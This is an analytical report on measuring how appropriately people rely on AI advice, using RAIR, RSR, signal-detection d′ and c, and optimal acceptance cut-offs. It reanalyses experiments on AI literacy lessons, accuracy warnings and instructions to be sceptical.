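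Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the group without highlighting is harder to accept. They take its RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise incorrect advice, but the same people kept their first answer about 70% of the time when the AI was right. Participants mostly kept their answers whatever the AI advised, and their d′ of 0.04 is close to no discrimination.

Even a real rise in d′ can come from people learning to notice when they are likely to be wrong, without knowing more about AI. When a person and the AI disagree on a two-choice question, the advice is right exactly when the person's first answer is wrong, so noticing their own likely mistakes can improve both percentages.

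### Agreement, switching and accuracy

Three simpler measures often appear alongside RAIR and RSR. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define them as follows:

- Agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's.
- Switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer.
- Accuracy under initial disagreement is the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct final answer.

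These are the results for the imaginary courses, assuming that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares:

| | Before training | After course C | After course D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement fraction** | 75% | 83% | 77% |
| **Switch fraction** | 33% | 54% | 39% |
| **Accuracy under initial disagreement** | 53% | 62% | 63% |

The agreement fraction combines reliance on the AI with coincidental agreement. Before training, 300 of the 400 final answers match the AI's, but 250 of those already matched before anyone saw the advice, so people who ignored the AI would still score 63%.

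The switch fraction leaves out those coincidences but counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. It can stay still while both kinds of switch change. In one group that He and colleagues studied, it was 47% before a tutorial and 48% after, while RAIR fell from 68% to 45% and RSR from 72% to 30%. (These were people who had underestimated their scores on the first set of questions. Such people tend to have done unusually well, so part of the fall may just be their luck running out.)

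Accuracy under initial disagreement hardly distinguishes course C from course D, although it looks the most like a measure of judgement. It depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. In the example, the AI is right in 100 of 150 disagreements, so people who always switched to its answer would score 67% and beat the graduates of both courses without using any judgement.

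Scores for "appropriate reliance" that combine correct acceptances and correct rejections can also rise just because people accept more advice. In a used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, adding written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points when people saw one overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw separate ones. But people did not overrule incorrect advice more often (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without), and the effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, so a general rise in acceptance would have raised the score. Mishra and colleagues warn against interpreting the gain as better discrimination.

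c also comes out lower if a study counts every match with the AI as acceptance. By that count, the people in the example accept 220 of 280 correct pieces of advice (79%) and 80 of 120 incorrect ones (67%) before training. Their d′ is then 0.36 and their c is −0.61, compared with 0.59 and +0.55 among disagreements alone. A d′ calculated from all cases also partly measures skill at the task, because people who are often right will often match correct advice without looking at it.

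Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported plain accuracy, the most common measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine RSR, eight reported the agreement fraction and about as many the switch fraction, and five reported accuracy under initial disagreement. Their list of measures includes neither d′ nor c, although any two-choice study that reports both RAIR and RSR provides enough data for at least a rough conversion to d′ and c.

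A measure's name is not a reliable guide to what a study measured. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that people gave up for incorrect advice, divided by all initial disagreements. In the example, that is 10 out of 150, or 7%. The formula for d′ instead uses the false-alarm rate, which divides the same 10 cases by the 50 in which the AI was wrong, giving 20%.

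### When training changes the first answers

RAIR and RSR became popular in research on explanations, where people give their first answer before they see the explanation for that question. A course comes before all the first answers, so it can change them. The tutorial that He and colleagues tested, for example, showed people the correct answers to logic questions and explained why their own choices were wrong, partly to improve their logic. People who improve will disagree with the AI on different questions, and the ratios include only questions where the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

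Suppose we randomly assign people to a course that teaches them to solve easy questions but doesn't change how they treat advice. With or without the course, people who are wrong about an easy question switch to the AI's correct answer 70% of the time, and people who are wrong about a hard one switch 30% of the time.

| First wrong, AI right | Untrained group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy questions** | 42 of 60 switched | 14 of 20 switched |
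| **Hard questions** | 12 of 40 switched | 12 of 40 switched |
| **RAIR** | 54% | 43% |

RAIR is 11 points lower in the trained group only because most of that group's remaining mistakes are on hard questions. RSR could change too, since the trained group now answers more easy questions correctly. If people defend those answers more firmly, RSR will rise as RAIR falls, and the course will seem to have made people more reluctant to take advice.

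Random assignment does not prevent this. It makes the groups alike before the course, but RAIR and RSR compare only the cases in which people later disagreed with the AI, and the course helped determine which cases those were. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Even a course that teaches nothing about the task could have this effect, because people who have just heard that AI is unreliable may put more effort into their first answers, and people who expect excellent advice may put in less.

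Researchers can easily check for this problem by comparing the accuracy of the two groups' first answers. A clear difference is a warning sign, although equal accuracy does not guarantee that the groups got the same questions wrong. Researchers can also compare how people responded to advice on the same question, using a statistical model that includes an effect for each question. This would fix the problem in the example above, but not fully in a real study, because the people who still get a question wrong after a course may differ from those who get it wrong without one.

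A stronger remedy is to collect first answers before the course. Everyone answers the questions, half of them take the course, and then everyone sees the AI's advice on the same questions and gives a final answer. The course can't affect which cases count, because the first answers, and therefore their disagreements with the AI, are already fixed. This works best when the course is only about AI. If it also teaches the task, some people will change an answer because of what they learned rather than the advice. Another group that takes the course and answers again without advice would show how often that happens.

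Researchers can also compare the groups on all questions, including those where the person and the AI initially agreed. Random assignment protects this comparison, but the result depends on both how people use advice and how skilled they are at the task.

### Few cases, several options and one-step tasks

Even a long test can leave few cases per person. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. At those rates, someone who answers 20 questions contributes about four cases to RAIR and fewer than three to RSR. Haduong and Smith gave each person only four pieces of incorrect advice under each kind of pressure. In the study by He and colleagues, each set of six questions included two pieces of incorrect advice, so one person's RSR for a set could only be 0%, 50%, 100% or undefined.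 The standard deviation of RSR between people was about 45 percentage points.

RAIR is undefined for a person whose first answers were right whenever the AI was right. Researchers who drop such people may lose some of their most able participants, and entering a zero gives these people the lowest possible score for answering correctly. The correction for extreme rates that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of items doesn't help, because it gives them a rate of 50% based on no data.

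Analysing individual decisions is better than calculating a percentage for each person. *Raising the Stakes* did this with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that allows for differences between people and between items. Each person then contributes as many decisions to the analysis as they had relevant cases, even if that is only one or none.

The conversion to d′ and c also assumes that there are only two possible answers. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review included tasks with more. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, people chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. If a person first answers "cold" and the AI answers "influenza" for a patient with dengue, both are wrong, and neither RAIR nor RSR counts the case, even if the person then accepts the AI's answer. This could happen often with four options, because two independent wrong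 answers will differ two times out of three if the wrong options are equally tempting.

With more than two options, people can also reject the AI's answer without keeping their own. Someone who is right at first, sees incorrect advice and moves to a third option lowers RSR without adopting the AI's answer, so 1 − RSR is no longer the false-alarm rate. To avoid this, researchers can calculate the rates directly, as the share of correct advice and the share of incorrect advice that people adopt when they initially disagree with it. They can still report RAIR and RSR beside these rates.

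In a one-step task, people see the advice before they answer, so there is no first answer from which to calculate RAIR or RSR. Four of the reviewed experiments included a one-step task. Berger and colleagues estimated acceptance in such datasets by comparison with a separate group that had no AI. If 40% of that group gave a different answer from the AI, and 30% of the group with advice did, then advice removed 10 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 25%. When everyone in the group without AI already agreed with the AI's answer, Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero. This counts cases in which nobody needed to change their mind as rejections, so it probably makes people look somewhat more reluctant to accept advice than they were.

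Researchers can also collect unaided answers in a separate session. In one of the reanalysed datasets, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, then diagnosed the same growths with AI advice at least two weeks later. In the second session they could see the advice from the start, much as they might at work. But doctors don't always give the same diagnosis twice, so some apparent switches to the AI's answer would have happened without the advice.

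The two-step task can itself change how people treat advice. He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking people for a first answer reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People who have committed to an answer may be less willing to give it up, so a two-step experiment could underestimate how much incorrect advice the same people would accept from a chatbot that answers before they have thought about the question.

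## When is more or less overall reliance an improvement in itself?

Course C, the imaginary course that encourages people to use AI more, leaves d′ almost unchanged, but its graduates decide correctly in 62% of the cases where they disagree with the AI, compared with 53% before training. Their decisions improve because the AI is right in two-thirds of these cases, and before the course they rejected most of its advice.

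Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because their definition requires people to differentiate between correct and incorrect advice. They argue that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well but are "merely complying" with it. The shift may still be useful. In signal detection theory, "bias" just means the position of a person's cut-off for accepting advice. Anyone who accepts or rejects advice has a cut-off, and some positions lead to fewer mistakes than others.

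### The best cut-off

Let q be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. In a two-choice task, the share of disagreements that end in a correct answer is:

accuracy = qH + (1 − q)(1 − F)

If a person lowers the cut-off slightly, they accept a little more correct advice and a little more incorrect advice. This is worth doing until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when:

q φ(d′/2 − c) = (1 − q) φ(d′/2 + c)

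Each φ is the height of one of the two bell curves at the cut-off. With equal spreads, the curve for correct advice is e^(d′c) times as high there as the curve for incorrect advice. So e^(d′c) must equal (1 − q)/q, and taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

c* = ln[(1 − q)/q] / d′

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on diagnostic aids, gives the same formula for signal detection tasks in general, with the probability of a signal in place of q. At the best cut-off, advice that barely qualifies for acceptance is as likely to be right as wrong.

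When q is one half, c* is zero. When q is higher, c* is negative and people should accept the AI's advice readily; when q is lower, c* is positive and they should be reluctant to accept it. In a two-choice task, q is above one half exactly when the AI is more accurate than the person's first answers, because only the cases where they disagree can make their accuracy differ.

The AI's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether more reliance is an improvement. In one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people judging book reviews were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. If their errors were independent, the AI was right in only about 42% of disagreements, so some reluctance to follow it was the better policy even though it was usually right.

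The same course can help in one setting and do harm in another:

| | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Accuracy if q = 2/3 | Accuracy if q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 40% | 20% | 53% | 67% |
| **After course C** | 62% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| **After course D** | 52% | 14% | 63% | 75% |
| **Accept everything** | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| **Reject everything** | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

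Course C raises accuracy by 9 points if the AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements and lowers it by 5 if the AI is right in one-third. Course D, which teaches people to recognise the AI's mistakes, raises accuracy in both cases.

But when q is two-thirds, accepting all advice beats the results of both courses, and using the best cut-off does slightly better still. With a d′ of 0.59, that cut-off (c*) is −1.18. People using it would accept 93% of correct advice and 81% of incorrect advice, and be right in 68% of disagreements. They would do better than the graduates of course D, whose d′ is nearly twice as high but who are still too reluctant to accept advice. If those graduates also moved to their own best cut-off (−0.61), they would be right in 75% of disagreements.

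### Why weak discrimination favours extreme policies

Because d′ is in the denominator, c* moves further from zero as discrimination gets worse. These are the best policies if the AI is right in 75% of disagreements:

| d′ | c* | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.20 | 99% | 97% | 75.1% |
| 1.0 | −1.10 | 94% | 73% | 77.7% |
| 2.0 | −0.55 | 94% | 33% | 87.3% |

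Before the person considers a piece of advice, the odds are three to one that it is right. Rejecting it makes sense only if it feels wrong to a degree that is at least three times as common with incorrect advice as with correct advice. If d′ is 0.5, advice almost never feels that wrong, so the person should accept nearly everything, and their judgement adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the accuracy they would get by accepting all of it. When d′ is zero, the best policy is to accept everything or reject everything.

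Schoeffer and colleagues prove a related result for tasks where people see the advice from the start. If people can't discriminate at all and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises linearly with how often they accept its advice. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, each additional 10 percentage points of acceptance adds 8 points of expected accuracy. Accepting more advice can raise these people's expected accuracy to the AI's own level, but not above it.

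Relying too little on an AI can also cancel out good judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who accept less than 80% of the advice from an AI that is 90% accurate can never be more accurate than the AI. Only 10% of the advice is wrong, so people who reject more than 20% of it reject more correct advice than incorrect advice, even if they catch every error.

Experiments with diagnostic aids suggest that people adjust their reliance too little to how good an aid is. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. They gave the aid too little weight, which hardly mattered when it was close to chance but lost them much of the benefit of the better aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, likewise concluded that people use aids less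 efficiently as the aids become more useful.

The formula shows why. Suppose that a signal is present half the time, the aid is equally reliable whether or not a signal is present, and a person's unaided d′ is 1. When the aid reports a signal, the person should lower their cut-off for saying "present" by 0.4 standard deviations if the aid is 60% reliable, by 1.7 if it is 85% reliable and by 3.2 if it is 96% reliable. Someone who always shifts by about half a standard deviation relies on the 60% aid by nearly the right amount, but far too little on the other two.

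### When the errors have different costs

So far both errors have counted as equally bad, which is rarely true. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. Cycling in the rain and driving on a dry day are both mistakes, but someone who hates getting wet should drive even when there is only a little cloud.

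Let K be the cost of accepting incorrect advice divided by the cost of rejecting correct advice. The best cut-off becomes:

c* = ln[K(1 − q)/q] / d′

*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of animals' choices, describes the equivalent rule for rewards geometrically. Each category's curve is multiplied by how common the category is and by how likely a correct response to it is to earn a reward. The best cut-off is where the two resulting curves cross.

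With q at two-thirds and d′ at 0.59, c* is −1.18 if accepting incorrect advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice. If it is four times as bad, c* is +1.18, and people should accept only 19% of correct advice and 7% of incorrect advice, even though the AI is still right in most of the disagreements.

K can also depend on what the AI recommends. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI disagree about a mole, and missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Wrongly accepting the AI's advice means a missed cancer if the AI calls the mole harmless, and c* is +1.18. It means an unnecessary biopsy if the AI calls the mole cancer, and c* is −3.54. The dermatologist should therefore usually overrule the AI when it calls a mole harmless and almost never when it calls one cancer. A single c for all the advice would average these two policies and might look neutral. A course that taught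 "be more sceptical of AI" would improve how the dermatologist responds to "harmless" calls but worsen the response to "cancer" calls.

### Separating the two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate separately what people lose by accepting too much or too little advice and what they lose by accepting it in the wrong cases. It starts from a contradiction in the literature. Teams of people and AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people accept too little advice. Yet when researchers count errors, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting incorrect advice, which suggests that people accept too much.

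They argue that the usual definition of over-reliance is flawed partly because it judges each acceptance by how the case turned out. A doctor who accepts advice that had a 90% chance of being right counts as over-reliant if the advice turns out to be wrong. The definition also treats all such errors alike, whether the AI was about as likely as the doctor to be right or much less likely.

Guo and colleagues instead treat the person as choosing, in each case, between two recommendations: their own first answer and the AI's. They then compare the person's actual score with three others:

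- The rational baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the first answers, whichever is better.
- The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the person, works out how likely each recommendation is to be right, and picks the better one every time.
- The mis-reliant rational benchmark is the best score that this ideal decision-maker could get while accepting the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements as the person did. They rank the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage and accept from the top until they reach that share.

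The reliance loss is the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark. The discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from the rational baseline to the rational benchmark, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two recommendations.

In the example with courses C and D, the AI is right in 100 of the 150 disagreements, so always following it gets 100 right. If the ideal decision-maker could get all 150 right, the distance from baseline to benchmark is 50.

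| | Before training | After course C | After course D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI answers accepted** | 50 | 81 | 59 |
| **Correct final answers** | 80 | 93 | 95 |
| **Best possible at that acceptance** | 100 | 131 | 109 |
| **Reliance loss** | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| **Discrimination loss** | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

Course C cuts the reliance loss by more than half, as we would expect. But it also nearly doubles the discrimination loss, although d′ hardly changes, because discrimination loss depends on how much advice people accept. Someone who rejects everything has a discrimination loss of zero, since there is only one way to reject everything. Discrimination loss is useful for finding where a group is losing accuracy now, but it can't replace d′ for judging whether a course improved discrimination.

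### What the framework showed about three experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments, including a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people without help were right 51% of the time. In all five conditions where participants saw the AI's verdict, they did worse than if they had always accepted it. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. In this experiment, though, accepting the AI's verdict more often would have been an improvement in itself.

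They also found that participants who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of important words, but about the same reliance loss. They suggest that the statement helped people work out when the AI was the better judge. Since the same figure applied to every review, it could have done so only in combination with something that varied, such as how sure people were of their own answers.

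The pattern was very different in a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from the US law school admission test and an AI chosen to be about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either the AI or people alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further, and the researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirm that people accepted more advice than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

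The formula for accuracy shows why the level of acceptance can matter so little. If the AI is right in half of the disagreements, each extra acceptance made without judgement is as likely to help as to hurt. In this experiment, a warning against over-reliance would have addressed a real problem but barely improved anyone's answers.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, and others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought how often they accepted the AI's predictions closer to the best level, without helping them see which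 ones to accept.

These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could know. For the main analysis, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that fits the observed outcomes too closely and so sets the benchmark too high. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. They acknowledge that in practice an intervention aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

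### How combined scores reward a shift

In a two-choice task, the combined "appropriate reliance" scores described earlier are the same as the accuracy of the final decisions. They are a reasonable measure of whether people decided well, but they can't explain why.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which the AI was right 75% of the time, is a clear example. Of its two most different groups, each with 60 people, one saw only the overall verdict and the other also saw separate verdicts and written explanations.

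| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice accepted** | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| **Incorrect advice rejected** | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| **Combined score** | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| **d′** | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| **c** | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The combined score rose by 5 points, but people caught fewer of the AI's errors. Converting the rates shows that d′ rose by 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.14 if we treat all the answers as independent, while c fell by 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.07. People therefore accepted advice more readily, but did not clearly get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion by plotting rejection of incorrect advice against acceptance of correct advice. The line between the groups had a slope of −0.88, compared with the −1 expected if acceptance of correct and incorrect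 advice had risen by the same amount.

The score rose because the AI gave three times as many correct verdicts as incorrect ones, so a gain of 9.6 points on three-quarters of the trials outweighed a loss of 8.4 points on the remaining quarter. The same acceptance rates would have raised the score by only 0.6 points if the AI had been right half the time, and would have lowered it by 3.9 points if the AI had been right a quarter of the time.

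The shift towards accepting the AI's advice was still an improvement for these participants, and a larger shift could have helped more. Across all four groups, people rejected correct advice about twice as often as they rejected incorrect advice. Anyone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 75%, more than any group did. But Mishra and colleagues point out that the same shift could reduce accuracy if people were more reliable than the AI.

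A combined score can rise a lot even when discrimination gets worse. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half its advice at random, so their accuracy is 50%. One intervention lowers acceptance to 30%, and people accept only correct advice. Another raises acceptance to 90%, and people reject only correct advice. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60%, but the second makes people worse than chance at telling correct from incorrect advice, since they accept all of the incorrect advice and only some of the correct advice.

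Giving both kinds of advice equal weight doesn't make a score neutral either. H − F, like the sum of RAIR and RSR, is highest when c is zero, whatever the value of q, whereas accuracy is highest at c*. A person who moves from c* towards zero will therefore improve on H − F but become less accurate. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives separate best cut-offs for accuracy, reward and H − F.

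### Tests in which half the advice is wrong

Experimenters often make half the advice incorrect so that they have enough errors to study. This also changes which cut-off scores best. Courses A and B, the two imaginary courses that made people warier, show how much it can matter. If acceptance rates stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, people handle the following shares of advice correctly:

| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 30% of the time |
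|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 60% | 76% | 52% |
| **After course A** | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| **After course B** | 70% | 70% | 70% |

On a test where half the advice is wrong, course A looks slightly useful and course B very useful. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, course A lowers people's scores by 14 points. Course B lowers them by 6, although it greatly improves discrimination, because it also makes people too sceptical of such an accurate system.

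It is just as easy to mistake an increase in reliance for an improvement that holds everywhere. On a test where the AI is right 90% of the time, a course that undid the effect of course A would raise scores from 62% to 76%. The same course would lower scores from 62% to 52% for people whose AI is right only 30% of the time, such as experts who consult it only on the hardest cases.

Real acceptance rates may change, since people can notice how often an AI is right and adjust. But a short course followed by a short test gives them little chance to adjust, and a general lesson in scepticism may carry over to tools that deserve more trust than the one in the test.

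*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested people on AI predictions that were less accurate than the models usually were. Its 46 participants used two AI models to help them decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases, a problem known as class imbalance, and diagnosed dengue too often. The models were right about 82% and 73% of the time, respectively, but the researchers showed participants 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each.

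RAIR was 55% with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one, while RSR was 58% and 75% respectively. People using the unbalanced model were much more reluctant to give up their own answers. The researchers suggest that some noticed the systematic errors and stopped relying on the model altogether, even though such a model can still be fairly accurate. That reluctance would do more harm in ordinary use, where most of the model's predictions are correct, than it did in the test.

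Participants also had a reason to doubt the model that was unrelated to its accuracy. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, but dengue was over-represented in the test of the unbalanced model. Participants who rejected "dengue" because it was so unlikely were using the base rate they had been given, yet their answer counted as an error whenever the patient did have dengue. The unbalanced model's advice still roughly doubled the odds of a dengue diagnosis relative to the balanced model's, and over time participants chose dengue more often even before they saw the advice.

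With an unbalanced model, the best policy is to be more sceptical of the diagnosis it gives too often and readier to accept the others. Suppose that, in cases where a person and the model disagree, the model is right in 10 of 50 when its diagnosis is dengue and in 40 of 50 when it is something else. A person who rejects every dengue diagnosis and accepts all the others will accept 80% of the correct advice and 20% of the incorrect advice, giving a d′ of 1.68, without needing any ability to judge individual patients. A course can therefore improve discrimination by teaching people which diagnoses to doubt, whereas teaching them to doubt the model in general only moves c.

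## What happens to reliance when people are taught AI's limits or told to be sceptical?

Lessons on AI's limits usually aim to reduce over-reliance, but over-reliance can also fall because people accept less AI output, whether good or bad, as the graduates of course A did. Several recent studies of lessons, warnings and instructions gave people both good and bad AI output, so we can use their results to estimate d′ and c at least roughly.

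### More caution with good and bad advice

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 randomly chosen students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only the opening, which introduced ChatGPT and listed its strengths.

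The full text took about four minutes to read. It explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave tips on writing prompts, and showed real mistakes, including an answer that described an Estonian statesman as a wrestler. It warned that ChatGPT can get even simple maths and logic problems wrong, that it sounds confident even when it is wrong, and that its errors are hard to predict.

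Each puzzle then appeared above a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and the students said whether they would use its recommendation. If they said no, they chose from four other answers.

| | Opening only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice accepted** | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| **Incorrect advice accepted (over-reliance)** | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| **Correct advice rejected (under-reliance)** | 19.1% | 36.8% |
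| **d′** | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| **c** | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Puppart and Aru report the error rates but not d′ or c, which were calculated for this report from their group averages. Over-reliance was 7 points lower after the full text, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24, one-sided; about 0.47, two-sided). Under-reliance was 18 points higher (p = 0.025, two-sided).

The students who read the full text had a c 0.36 higher and a d′ 0.36 lower. Each student had only four puzzles of each kind, so trial noise alone gives the difference in d′ a standard error of about 0.31 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.96 to +0.25. The text may therefore have reduced discrimination, left it unchanged or modestly improved it. The difference in c has a standard error of about 0.15, so a shift towards caution is fairly likely. Both standard errors are somewhat too small because they ignore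 differences between students.

Puppart and Aru considered whether seeing AI's flaws had put students off its advice in general. They thought this explanation fit poorly, because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall slightly, and the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. That range easily includes an 18-point fall, which would equal the fall in acceptance of correct advice.

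If students had developed a general aversion to advice, with d′ staying at 0.73 while c rose to −0.15, the signal detection model predicts that they would have accepted 70% of correct advice and 42% of incorrect advice. They actually accepted 63% and 49%, each with a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a general aversion is still a reasonable explanation.

Students who took longer to decide accepted incorrect advice less often, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes partly from fast thinking. But, as in *Raising the Stakes*, slower students also accepted correct advice less often. The lesson did not slow students down, since the two groups took about the same time.

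Some students may have rejected ChatGPT's advice because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, not because they thought the advice was wrong. The full text could have encouraged this, since it ended by reminding students that ChatGPT is a tool and not a replacement for thinking. If these students then reached the same correct answer as ChatGPT, they would not find it among the four remaining options, and the study would count them as under-reliant.

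Rejecting bad advice didn't help students much either. Across the four puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong, students rejected its answer 69 times and chose the right answer 22 of those times (32%). Guessing among four options would give 25%. Overall, students got 43% of the puzzles right, compared with the 50% they would have got by accepting all of ChatGPT's answers.

ChatGPT's solutions contained errors that students could have noticed without solving the puzzles. In one solution, an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer. 21 students accepted another that included a six-year-old, although the puzzle allowed only the ages 3, 8, 12 and 14. The text recommended asking ChatGPT for its reasoning, to make flaws easier to see, but gave no practice in finding them. Its other tips were to ask the same question several times and to check facts elsewhere, which are of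 little use with a screenshot of a maths puzzle.

The text may also have told students little new about ChatGPT's failings. Compared with the other group, its readers felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly more about its limits. If they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, the examples would mostly have reminded them to be suspicious.

Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. They had no similar rule for the short version, so the two groups may have differed slightly in how carefully they read.

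### Warnings and what people can check for themselves

A warning can work better when people can easily check the AI's answer. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked 175 university students to diagnose a fictional disease from pictures of tissue samples. Half of the students used the simple rule that more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and the other half used the reverse. All of them practised until they could apply their rule.

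An AI then suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Before participants started, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. A control group read nothing about the AI's accuracy.

The fairest comparison is with samples that had 60% dark cells and 40% light cells. These were just as hard to judge, but the AI was right about them.

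| | No accuracy information | "80% correct" | "20% wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice followed (60/40 samples)** | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| **Incorrect advice followed (40/60 samples)** | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| **d′** | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| **c** | −0.55 | −0.36 | −0.17 |

The d′ and c values again come from converting the group averages. Compared with the control group, the group that read about the error rate had a d′ 0.40 higher and a c 0.37 higher. The standard errors, which allow for the large variation between participants, are roughly 0.28 for d′ and 0.14 for c. So the warning clearly made people more cautious, and it may have improved discrimination too.

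If discrimination did improve, it was probably because some participants had been copying the AI's label and the warning made them look at the cells. They probably hadn't learned anything about when this AI fails, since the warning didn't mention which samples the AI got wrong.

Participants in this experiment could get nearly every sample right without the AI, so being sceptical of it could hardly hurt their accuracy. They followed almost all the correct advice whether or not they had seen the warning, so there was little under-reliance to measure. In a later experiment in the same paper, participants with AI help made more errors than a group working without it, even when they had seen a warning, so they would have done better to ignore the AI. On a harder task, scepticism might lead people to reject correct advice and make more errors.

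Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the two wordings did not differ significantly when compared directly. The clear difference was between the "20% wrong" message and no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the samples that came with AI advice. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced errors on samples the AI got wrong.

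A broader instruction to be sceptical had almost no effect in *Interacting with fallible AI*, a set of four experiments that researchers at Paderborn University published in May 2025. Participants classified images alone in one session and with an AI's advice in another, at least a day later. In two experiments they sorted geometric shapes into two types, and in the other two they decided whether pictures were real or AI-made.

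Before the second session, everyone read that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. Half also read that some errors would be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

The researchers' d′ measures task performance, meaning how well people told one type of shape from another, or real pictures from fake ones. AI advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the group told to be sceptical and by 0.89 in the other group. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice, and incorrect advice hurt both groups about equally. The researchers conclude that the instruction reduced over-reliance only slightly, if at all, and caused some under-reliance.

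Task performance depends on people's skill with the images as well as on how they use advice. But the researchers also counted how often people switched from their answer in the first session to the AI's answer in the second, and these counts give a d′ for the advice itself:

| | Sceptical instruction | Information only |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to correct advice** | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| **Switched to incorrect advice** | 34.3% | 34.8% |
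| **d′** | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| **c** | −0.12 | −0.13 |

These rates are almost identical, and they are based on more than 11,000 disagreements. Some of the switches were probably second thoughts unrelated to the AI, but those would affect both groups alike.

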